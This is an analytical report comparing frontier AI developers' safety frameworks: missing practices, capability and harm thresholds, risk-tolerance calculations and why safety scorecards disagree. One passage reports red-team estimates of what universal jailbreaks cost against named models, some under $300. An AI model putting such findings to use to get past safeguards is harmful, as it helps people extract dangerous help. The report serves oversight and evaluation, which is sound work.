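On nine of SaferAI's 65 criteria, no company scored above 10%, so a framework that combined the companies' best provisions would have the same gaps.

| Missing practice | Best score | Companies with that score |
|---|---|---|
| Searching internally for unknown risks before release | 10% | Amazon, G42, NVIDIA |
| Having outsiders search for unknown risks | 10% | Amazon |
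| Using the results of open-ended tests to revise risk models | 10% | NVIDIA |
| Attaching a probability to the risk tolerance | 10% | OpenAI, Meta, Magic |
| Stating tolerance as numerical severity times probability | 0% | None |
| Consulting the public or regulators about tolerance | 10% | Google DeepMind |
| Justifying a looser tolerance than other industries have | 0% | None |
| Setting numerical targets for misuse safeguards | 10% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
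| Promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | None |

Some of these nine failures overlap. Four concern risk tolerance, and a company that hasn't stated a numerical tolerance can hardly justify how its tolerance differs from aviation's.

#### Unknown risks

Companies mostly test for dangers they have already listed. An open-ended search would give experts time with a new model to look for harms, or routes to harm, that nobody had planned for. Amazon and G42 indicated that such testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA indicated that it might test for emerging ones, but none described a process for doing so.

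OpenAI's 2023 beta framework set up a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, and acknowledged that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". SaferAI found no such process in the 2025 version. Comparing only current frameworks would make the practice look untried, even though a leading developer once committed to it.

Meta did better after release, scoring 75% for bringing new risks into its assessments. It committed to designing new tests when experts identified new threat scenarios. But that process starts only once a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so Meta could miss a model that makes one difficult step much easier.

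#### Targets for safeguards

None of the frameworks set a numerical target for safeguards, such as jailbreaks succeeding less than 1% of the time. OpenAI came closest to a useful description, with separate goals for resisting jailbreaks, detecting misuse and limiting access to trusted users, but it didn't state how well any of these safeguards had to work. Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than Sol did, but without a target an outsider can't tell whether Astra's resistance was good enough.

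Companies might reply that any such percentage depends on how hard the testers try, and that attackers will find new methods. Testers could instead measure what an attack costs. In July 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably getting each of four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, below an estimated $14,000. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and Grok for $24 in its weakest domain.

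A framework could therefore set a minimum cost of attack and raise it for more dangerous models. The results also differ between companies whose frameworks scored the same on misuse safeguards. In 2025 SaferAI gave Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, but a year later Google DeepMind's model was far cheaper to break than the other two companies' models.

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, built entirely from defences that developers already use. Like the peer ceiling, it borrows from several companies, but it sets a minimum for every developer. Because the defences are in use, a developer would find it harder to dismiss them as promises that are easy to make, but a standard assembled this way can't include a defence that nobody has built.

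#### Risk tolerance

Some companies defined how severe a disaster would have to be to meet their threshold. OpenAI set its threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company attached a probability. A disaster of that severity could have a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of happening, so the severity threshold alone isn't enough to decide whether to release the model.

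SaferAI's example of a complete risk tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Stating a limit could help even a company that badly misestimates its risk, because outsiders could ask how it reached its estimate and whether the limit is reasonable.

#### Outside evaluators

An AI company needs no new science and little money to promise that it won't interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Without such a promise, readers of a favourable report can't know whether the company blocked an unfavourable one. The company may have good reason to remove instructions for making a weapon from a report, but its promise could list narrow exceptions like this.

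### Thin plans for the most dangerous models

Several frameworks also described protections in less detail for more dangerous models. Anthropic specified its protections for ASL-2 but described those for ASL-3, a higher safety level, mostly by the results they should achieve. G42 defined measures against misuse for its first three levels but not for the fourth. OpenAI described security in detail for models at its High level but not for those at its Critical level.

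A framework is supposed to settle protections before a company has a valuable model it wants to release, though companies can defend leaving them out by saying that detailed plans for future models would soon be out of date. OpenAI's gap became a practical problem in 2026, when Astra reached the Critical level.

### What has changed in 2026

SaferAI scored the 2025 frameworks. OpenAI hasn't changed its Preparedness Framework since then, so all nine shared gaps remain in it. Anthropic has rewritten its framework and Google DeepMind has revised its own, and they may have closed some of the gaps, but the scores don't cover those changes.

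The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that all five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It added that these "sometimes lack" numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The word "sometimes" suggests that each of these features now appears in at least one of the five frameworks, so its absence from others would be a peer gap.

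The Future of Life Institute also credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits. Those commitments could help with independent oversight, but they wouldn't by themselves ensure that outside evaluators can publish their findings, since a company can hire an auditor and still control what the auditor publishes.

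## When is an unusual threshold unjustified?

An unusual threshold is harder to judge than a missing protection, because it may be a mistake or the only well-reasoned threshold in the group. A reader first has to check that the thresholds really differ, since developers often use the same word for different things.

### Thresholds for biological weapons

A threshold for biological weapons has four parts: whose ability the model raises, whether the weapon is known or new, how much the model helps, and the baseline for measuring that help. The table splits five developers' thresholds into these parts. For Meta, it uses the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the company's previous framework in April 2026. For Microsoft, it uses the 2025 wording that METR quotes. OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, and the company repeats them as Tier 2 and Tier 3 in its *Frontier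 Governance Framework*.

| Developer and level | Whose ability | Weapon | How much help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | New | Stands in for a world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 |
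| OpenAI, Critical | Experts | New | "Enable" | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Any in its reference scenarios | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Meta, outcome 1 | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Known, medium-impact | "Substantially contribute" | No general-purpose AI |
| Meta, outcome 2 | Well-resourced, high-skilled groups | Equivalent to known, high-impact | "Substantially contribute" | No general-purpose AI |
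| Meta, outcome 3 | Groups with extensive resources | New | "Substantially contribute" | No general-purpose AI |
| Microsoft, High (2025) | People with a STEM education, or experts | Known for the former, new for the latter | "Meaningful uplift" | Current tools, including open-weight models |

Most of these developers set one level for models that help people with modest training make known weapons and another for models that help experts make new ones. But levels with the same name can cover different capabilities. Microsoft's "medium-skilled" person has a STEM education, which roughly matches OpenAI's novice and the undergraduate degree that Anthropic gives as an example of a basic technical background. Microsoft's Critical level includes help for people with less skill than that. Matching Microsoft's Critical level to OpenAI's by name could therefore mean comparing help for low-skilled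 people making known weapons with help for experts making new ones.

The amount of help is the vaguest part. "Significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially" have no agreed order, so nobody can say whether Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is higher or lower than OpenAI's. Anthropic is more specific about new weapons. Its threshold is whether the model would let a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. This gives evaluators the same question to answer, though they could still disagree about the answer. The actor in this threshold has changed since 2025, when it was a moderately resourced state programme.

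Baselines also differ in whether they change as AI improves. Those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta do not. Meta's comes from its rule that an outcome belongs in the framework only if people could not achieve it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools now available, and Amazon looks for "material" uplift beyond public research and existing tools. Their baselines rise whenever somebody releases a better tool.

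The Forum sees problems with both fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI, and a developer that keeps to its baseline may fall behind less careful rivals. A moving baseline can account for these changes, but it permits "risk creep", in which many models each add a little danger and together add a lot.

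Suppose a group without AI has a 2% chance of making a weapon, and a developer's threshold is an increase of five percentage points. Ten successive models each raise the chance by two points. The third model crosses the threshold if the baseline is fixed at 2%, but no model crosses it if the baseline includes the previous model, even though the tenth leaves the group with a 22% chance.

That is a strong argument against relying only on a moving baseline, but it doesn't prove that a fixed baseline is always right. A developer prevents little harm by withholding dangerous help that everybody can already get for free.

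### Thresholds for automated AI research

Developers mostly base their thresholds for automated AI research on how fast AI progress becomes. Stelling and colleagues quote one of OpenAI's thresholds as a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with this pace lasting several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number.

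OpenAI and Anthropic measure from different starting points, so OpenAI's factor of five may not be much looser than Anthropic's factor of two. OpenAI compares the pace of progress with 2024. Anthropic compares it with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen under those conditions. The two thresholds would coincide if progress without AI's help were already 2.5 times as fast as in 2024. If it were still at the 2024 pace, models would reach Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's.

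Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean that two normal years of progress happen in one. If effective computing power (more hardware combined with better algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed and about 59,000-fold at five times the normal speed. Anthropic warns against confusing this with doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

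Two of the companies also have a threshold based on replacing staff. Anthropic's applies when models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Google DeepMind's applies when a model could fully automate the work of "any team" improving AI at Google, at roughly the team's cost. A model that did all the research at four times the human cost would meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google DeepMind's.

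None of this explains why the right factor should be two or five. Meta's new framework suggests a way to find out, because one of its scenarios for losing control is that new capabilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. Suppose a new generation of models normally takes twelve months and a thorough evaluation takes four. Evaluators could keep up at double speed, when a generation takes six months, but not at five times the speed, when it takes about ten weeks. With these invented figures, the threshold should be below a factor of three. A developer that could evaluate a model thoroughly in one month would have a better case for five.

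### How large a harm counts

Developers also differ on how large a disaster must be before their frameworks apply. The table includes a government standard that the Frontier Model Forum cites.

| Source | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's framework (2025) | More than 100 | Over $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
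| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 | $1 billion |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |

The widest difference in the table is between two OpenAI documents. OpenAI wrote the newer one for legal compliance and notes in it that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A reader who used only one of these documents could present OpenAI as either the strictest developer or the loosest, depending on which one they chose.

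The figures also imply different trade-offs between lives and money. xAI's limits equate one death with $10 million in damage. If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework equates one death or grave injury with $100 million in damage. No single valuation of a life would produce both pairs, so at least one company probably chose its two figures separately.

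### Why statistics won't settle it

With a large set of measurements, a statistician might flag any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. This rule can't work for ten frameworks. In a set of n values, the furthest that any value can be from the mean is

(n − 1) / √n

sample standard deviations. For ten values that is 9/√10, or about 2.85. One developer could set its limit a million times higher than everyone else's and the rule would still not flag it.

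A cut-off of two standard deviations helps only a little, because extreme values inflate the standard deviation, which makes them harder to detect. If eight developers set a limit of 1 and two set a limit of 100, the two high limits are only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Methods based on the median are less affected by extreme values, but if more than half the developers copy the same number, the typical distance from the median is zero, so even a tiny departure from that number counts as infinitely unusual.

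In practice there aren't even ten comparable numbers. Only a few developers give a number for the size of harm, and some count injuries while others count only deaths. Many of the other thresholds use adjectives instead of numbers. An analyst would have to convert them all to one scale, and the choice of scale could create an outlier or remove one. Even a perfect statistical test would show only that a threshold is unusual, not that it is unjustified.

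### Five questions to ask about an outlier

A more useful test looks at the reasons for a threshold:

1. Does it still differ from the others once the definitions line up?
2. Do the developer's circumstances explain the difference, such as how capable its models are, whether it releases their weights, and who uses them?
3. Has the developer given a reason?
4. What estimate of the risk would make this number the right one?
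5. Would a small change in the number alter a decision?

An apparent outlier can disappear once the definitions are compared. Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+ for models that reach its weapons threshold, while Anthropic recommends roughly Security Level 4 across the industry for models that help with new weapons. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns people with low to medium resources, who the company says are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft. Anthropic's threshold concerns well-resourced teams, which could be better at stealing a model. The recommendations therefore differ at least partly because the companies have different attackers in mind.

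A company's circumstances can justify some differences but not others. A company whose models are far behind the frontier can reasonably postpone detailed thresholds for abilities they are unlikely to have soon. A company that releases its weights has good reason to be stricter, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the model back.

A stated reason is useful even when it is wrong, because outsiders can then argue with it. OpenAI says it has no detailed levels for nuclear weapons because the necessary information is largely classified, the materials are hard to obtain, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Someone with access to the classified information could check whether that is a good reason. Anthropic gave a more debatable reason in July 2026, when it clarified its threshold for automated research.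 If AI were speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed constant, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the steady trend might continue. A critic could reply that a company in this position already depends on AI for much of its research, and that this dependence is dangerous however fast the research progresses.

Common thresholds need reasons too. If five developers share a threshold that none of them has explained, and a sixth has explained why it uses a different one, the sixth developer's threshold is better justified.

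The urgency of the dispute depends on where existing models fall relative to the usual threshold and the unusual one. If every model is far below both, the difference has no immediate effect, and there is time to settle it. If a model falls between the two, one developer would restrict it and another would release it.

### Deriving a threshold from a risk estimate

A developer can work backwards from its risk tolerance to find out which estimate would justify its threshold. Stelling and colleagues recommend starting with the tolerance, then choosing a measurable capability threshold and a measurable target for the safeguards. The developer should then use a risk model to show why meeting the target keeps the risk within the tolerance. None of the twelve companies scored above 50% for showing this in its 2025 framework.

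A very simple risk model for one kind of attack is

added risk per year ≈ N × b × (p₁ − p₀)

Here N is the number of serious attempts each year and b is the share of them that get past the model's safeguards. An attempt succeeds with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, so p₁ − p₀ is the uplift. The approximation works as long as the result is small. If the developer will accept an added risk of at most T per year, the most uplift it can allow is

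p₁ − p₀ ≤ T / (N × b)

Suppose T is 0.1% and there are two serious attempts each year. Without safeguards, b is 1 and the developer can allow an uplift of only 0.05 percentage points. That is its capability threshold, because a model that provided more uplift would need safeguards. With safeguards that stop 95% of attempts, b is 0.05 and the developer can allow 1 percentage point. The calculation also shows roughly how much openness matters. If anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, b returns to 1 and the limit on uplift is one-twentieth of the limit for the protected model.

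The main objection is that nobody knows these numbers. If attempts could occur anywhere from once every five years to twenty times a year, the allowable uplift for the protected model ranges from ten percentage points down to 0.1. A developer that wanted to release a model could choose the convenient end of that range and present the result as scientific. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical and empirical data. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

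These are good reasons not to trust a single precise figure, but replacing the figure with an adjective doesn't remove the uncertainty. A developer that decides a model's help is not yet "meaningful" has still made an unwritten judgement about how many people would misuse it and how often they would succeed. Google DeepMind makes the estimates despite their uncertainty, because they indicate the rough size of the harm and help it decide which scenarios to prioritise.

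A wide range can also be enough to make a decision. In the example, an uplift of 15 points is too much even on the most optimistic assumption about attempts, and an uplift of 0.05 points is acceptable even on the most pessimistic one. Only models with an uplift between 0.1 and 10 points are in doubt, and a developer could treat those as over the limit until it has better evidence. OpenAI says it has already done something similar, treating models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Risk estimates are therefore more useful for checking whether a threshold is roughly reasonable than for setting its exact value.

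### Meta's "uniquely enable" standard

Before April 2026, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. This looked much looser than OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance, partly because the comparison was between different levels. According to the passage METR quotes, Meta would stop development if a model reached the Critical level and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk, but it defined its High and moderate levels by uplift, as other developers do.

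The rest of the difference was harder to defend. Meta has a long history of releasing its models openly, which is a reason for a stricter threshold. It probably chose a looser one because it focused on "net new" outcomes, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as outcomes people couldn't achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. But even an equally good alternative may not stay available, since a rival could add safeguards to its model or withdraw it.

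The standard also fails when two developers release similar models. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 20% chance with either model. Each model adds 19 percentage points, but neither is unique, so neither developer would have to stop. Meta's standard would therefore be justified only if a second source of dangerous help added almost no risk and somebody else was already dealing with the first. The uniqueness requirement could easily have changed a decision, since many models might help substantially without being the only ones that do. By this test, the old standard was an unjustified outlier.

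Meta has since abandoned most of it. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (8 April 2026) presents the new framework as "more rigorous". A model is now at the High level if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and at the Critical level if continuing to develop it could do so. A model is also still at the Critical level if deploying it could uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment setting.

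This remaining clause matters much less. If a model's deployment would contribute substantially but not uniquely, Meta still can't release the model without adequate safeguards, though it may continue developing it. Meta has also changed what happens when a model reaches the Critical level. It used to say it would stop development if it couldn't mitigate the risk. Now it says it will continue only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. That still implies a pause, but Meta decides for itself when the safeguards are good enough.

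### xAI's benchmark scores

xAI is unusual in a different way. METR observes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies. In its 2025 framework, xAI sets out numerical thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize" to manage risk. Microsoft, by contrast, prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is still developing.

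A capability threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" describes a danger, whereas a benchmark score is a measurement that may or may not indicate that danger. It is therefore fairer to compare xAI's scores with the tests that other developers use to decide whether a model has reached their thresholds. Many of those developers also use numbers at this stage. OpenAI, for example, sets performance levels in advance for the automated tests it runs before deployment.

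Stating the number in the framework lets outsiders check whether a model passed and prevents the company from reinterpreting the threshold after seeing the result. The European Union's Code of Practice also requires developers to define risk tiers that are "measurable". On this point, xAI is closer to the external standard than the majority of companies, which describe their thresholds only in qualitative terms, so their approach needs more justification than xAI's.

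The case against fixed scores is that they can measure the wrong thing. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, in October 2024, it explained that predefined tests might miss emerging risks or lead to more caution than the real danger required, and that its most accurate tests changed frequently. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this worry. Even after the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the company still needed new flaws and outside specialists to judge how dangerous it was.

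For a particular score to be the right threshold, xAI would need evidence that models below it leave the risk within its tolerance. It would also need to allow for error in the score. On a benchmark with 200 independent questions, a model that scores 70% has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

If the threshold were 70%, a developer would make different decisions about models scoring 69% and 71%, even though the test can't distinguish between them. The developer can reduce this problem by setting the threshold well below the level it is worried about and investigating further when a model reaches that threshold.

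OpenAI uses low scores to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI also considers expert testing and other evidence. Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" have a similar purpose. xAI is therefore right to put numbers in its framework, but a score shouldn't be the whole threshold unless xAI can show how it relates to harm. The word "may" also removes much of the benefit of stating a number.

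### A limit of one hundred deaths

xAI's definition of a catastrophe is an outlier in the strict direction. Its limit of 100 deaths is a twentieth of OpenAI's if "thousands" means 2,000. Some of this difference again comes from the definitions. OpenAI's figure in the Preparedness Framework includes grave injuries, so if an attack gravely injured three people for each one it killed, it would reach 2,000 casualties with 500 deaths. That is still five times xAI's limit. xAI's figure also applies only to misuse, and Stelling and colleagues found that the company had no corresponding limit for loss of control.

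Neither company's circumstances obviously explain the remaining gap, and neither company justified its number by comparison with other industries. Most of the twelve companies gave no figure, so there was hardly a majority against which to judge xAI's limit too low.

Which limit is better depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they become larger. OpenAI's limit, if taken as 2,000 deaths, leaves out disasters that kill fewer people than that. The table covers disasters that kill between 100 and one million people, and shows what share of the expected deaths would come from those below OpenAI's limit under three assumptions about how quickly disasters become rarer.

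| When the minimum size doubles, disasters become | Share of expected deaths from disasters killing 100 to 2,000 |
|---|---|
| About 30% less frequent | 4% |
| Half as frequent | 33% |
| A quarter as frequent | 95% |

In the first case, OpenAI's higher limit leaves out a very small share of the expected deaths, so a company could reasonably concentrate on the largest disasters. In the last case, it leaves out nearly all the expected deaths. Nobody has enough data on AI-assisted attacks to know which row is closest to the truth, but a company that wants to ignore disasters with several hundred deaths should at least say why it expects them to matter so little.

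External standards don't settle the matter either. The UK's threshold of 1,000 deaths is closer to the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework than to xAI's, but the government uses it to identify the worst category of national emergency, not to decide which risks a company may overlook. OpenAI's newer threshold of 50 deaths is stricter than xAI's, so xAI's threshold, which looked extreme among the 2025 frameworks, now lies between OpenAI's two.

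Changing xAI's limit from 100 deaths to 150 would probably leave the same threat scenarios in its framework. Raising it to 2,000 could remove some, such as an attack on infrastructure that kills several hundred people. The strict limit is therefore defensible, but it doesn't make xAI's overall risk tolerance low, because xAI hasn't attached a probability to it. A company that accepted a 1% yearly chance of an attack killing 100 people would be accepting one expected death a year, twice as many as a company that accepted a 0.01% yearly chance of an attack killing 5,000.

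## Why do scorecards of the same developers disagree?

SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Another public scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. To judge which company manages risk better, a reader has to find out what each score covers and how much of it depends on the rater's judgement.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest of these scorecards. Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

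The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades. Each expert graded only domains in which they had expertise and decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

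| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

On this scale, an A+ is worth 4.3 points, a C+ 2.3 and a C 2.0. The institute appears to round down, so a tiny drop in score can lower a company's grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped from 2.31 in the previous edition to 2.28.

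The grades in the last column depend on more than the text of the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud haven't published a framework, but both got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. xAI has published one and scored only one step higher.

The institute acknowledges that its index relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose and that it can't verify their claims, so it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. It can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this, and the index may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. The institute also acknowledges that the experts' backgrounds affect their judgement, and that letting them choose their own weightings makes the grades less consistent.

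The Future of Life Institute changed its grades for two frameworks that had stayed the same, which gives a rough idea of how inconsistent the grades are. xAI's framework hasn't changed since August 2025, but its grade fell from D+ in December 2025 to D in July 2026. OpenAI's hasn't changed since April 2025, but its grade rose from C in July 2025 to C+ in December. The panel's membership changed a little, and reviewers may have raised their standards or reacted to other news about the companies. Whatever the reason, a one-step difference between two companies' frameworks is too small to mean much.

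### AI Lab Watch

In AI Lab Watch (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman tracked what companies were doing to prevent an AI catastrophe. He listed useful actions in seven categories and scored seven companies on them. The table shows his scores for Google DeepMind and Meta in July 2025, and how many percentage points each category added to the gap between them.

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Added to the gap |
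|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Preventing scheming by models | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Overall | 100% | 21% | 5% | about 16 |

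Google DeepMind's score later fell to 20%. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect Anthropic's rewritten policy, Meta's new framework or anything else from 2026. They still help explain why raters disagree, but they are an outdated guide to the companies.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have long had a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

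The researchers looked for three causes of disagreement:

- scope, where one agency rates something that another leaves out, such as lobbying;
- measurement, where two agencies rate the same thing using different indicators, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of court cases;
- weight, where agencies disagree about how much each thing matters.

To separate the three causes, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and, for each agency, gave every company a score in each category the agency covered. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each agency gave each category in its overall rating. From these scores and weights, they calculated that measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%.

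A small invented example shows how such a calculation can work. Two raters score the same developer:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 50% (weight 0.6) | 20% (weight 0.5) |
| Outside audits | 30% (weight 0.4) | Not rated |
| Safety research | Not rated | 80% (weight 0.5) |
| Total | 42% | 50% |

The scope effect comes from the categories that only one rater covers. Audits add 0.4 × 30 = 12 points to A's total and research adds 0.5 × 80 = 40 points to B's, so scope puts A 28 points behind. Testing, which both raters cover, adds 30 points to A's total and 10 to B's. That difference of 20 points can be split using the averages of the two weights (w) and the two scores (s):

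w_A s_A − w_B s_B = w̄ (s_A − s_B) + s̄ (w_A − w_B)

The first term is the measurement effect, 0.55 × 30 = 16.5 points. The second is the weight effect, 35 × 0.1 = 3.5 points. The three effects add up to −28 + 16.5 + 3.5 = −8, the difference between the totals. The totals are fairly close only because two large disagreements partly cancel out, so similar overall scores are weak evidence that two raters agree.

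Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company seemed to affect the scores it gave that company in individual categories. This "rater effect", often called a halo effect, explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Something similar could be happening in the AI Safety Index, where Anthropic had or tied for the best grade in every domain in December 2025, though it may simply have done better in all of them. Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't check whether reviewers who liked one part of a company's work graded the rest more generously.

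The reasons ESG ratings disagree apply to AI scorecards better than the ESG study's percentages do, because the regression behind those percentages can't be run on a handful of companies. Credit agencies all try to predict whether a borrower will default, and they work from standardised accounts. ESG agencies have no single outcome to predict, and companies have broad discretion over what they report. AI raters are in much the same position. Credit agencies can also learn from defaults where they went wrong, whereas a safety rater may never find out which company was closer to a catastrophe.

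### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Differences in scope explain part of the disagreement over these two companies. AI Lab Watch counts safety research, which contributed about 4 points of Google DeepMind's 16-point lead. SaferAI scores only the frameworks, so it leaves research out. It also gives a quarter of its total to governance, which isn't one of AI Lab Watch's categories. Without governance, the two companies would tie at about 23% in SaferAI's ratings.

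SaferAI's 2024 ratings covered more than the developers' safety frameworks. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported that SaferAI called Meta's risk management "very weak" and Google DeepMind's "weak". When SaferAI later rated only the frameworks, Meta ranked above Google DeepMind. The change in scope may not be the only cause, because Meta also published its framework between the two editions.

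What each scorecard measures probably matters more. Nearly half of AI Lab Watch's gap comes from risk assessment, where Stein-Perlman considered whether companies run evaluations to find out how dangerous their models are. SaferAI also considers testing, but looks at what a company's framework commits it to do. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A company that tests extensively but words its commitments loosely will do well on AI Lab Watch's scorecard and badly on SaferAI's.

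Different weights could change which company leads only on SaferAI's scorecard, where Google DeepMind and Meta nearly tie. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%. Even if risk treatment were the only dimension, its lead would be only 27% to 20%, so no weighting of SaferAI's four dimensions would produce a gap close to AI Lab Watch's. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored higher in all seven categories, so no weighting could put Meta ahead. This fits the ESG finding that weights contribute little to disagreement.

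Scorecards can disagree even when they have the same scope. The winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded frameworks on the same four dimensions as SaferAI, but gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. The institute praised Meta's risk modelling, as SaferAI did, but said that Meta set its trigger for safeguards too high. SaferAI's method doesn't mark a company down for that, so the two sets of raters could agree about what Meta had written and still disagree about how good it was.

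The reviewers' question matters more to a reader worried about catastrophe, but SaferAI's question is easier to answer consistently, and anyone can check SaferAI's answer against the text.

### What five companies can show

Only five developers have both a SaferAI score and an institute grade for a published framework. A rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order these developers, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Developers with the same grade share the average of their positions, so three tied for first are each ranked 2.

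| Developer | SaferAI, 2025 | Rank | Institute, winter 2025 | Rank | Institute, summer 2026 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | C+ | 2 | B- | 1 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | C+ | 2 | C+ | 2 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | D+ | 4.5 | C- | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | C+ | 2 | C | 3 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | D+ | 4.5 | D | 5 |

Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. In summer 2026, Meta and Google DeepMind each differ by one place from SaferAI's order and the others match, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. The winter grades include ties, so they require the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks, which is 5/√(10 × 7.5), or about 0.58.

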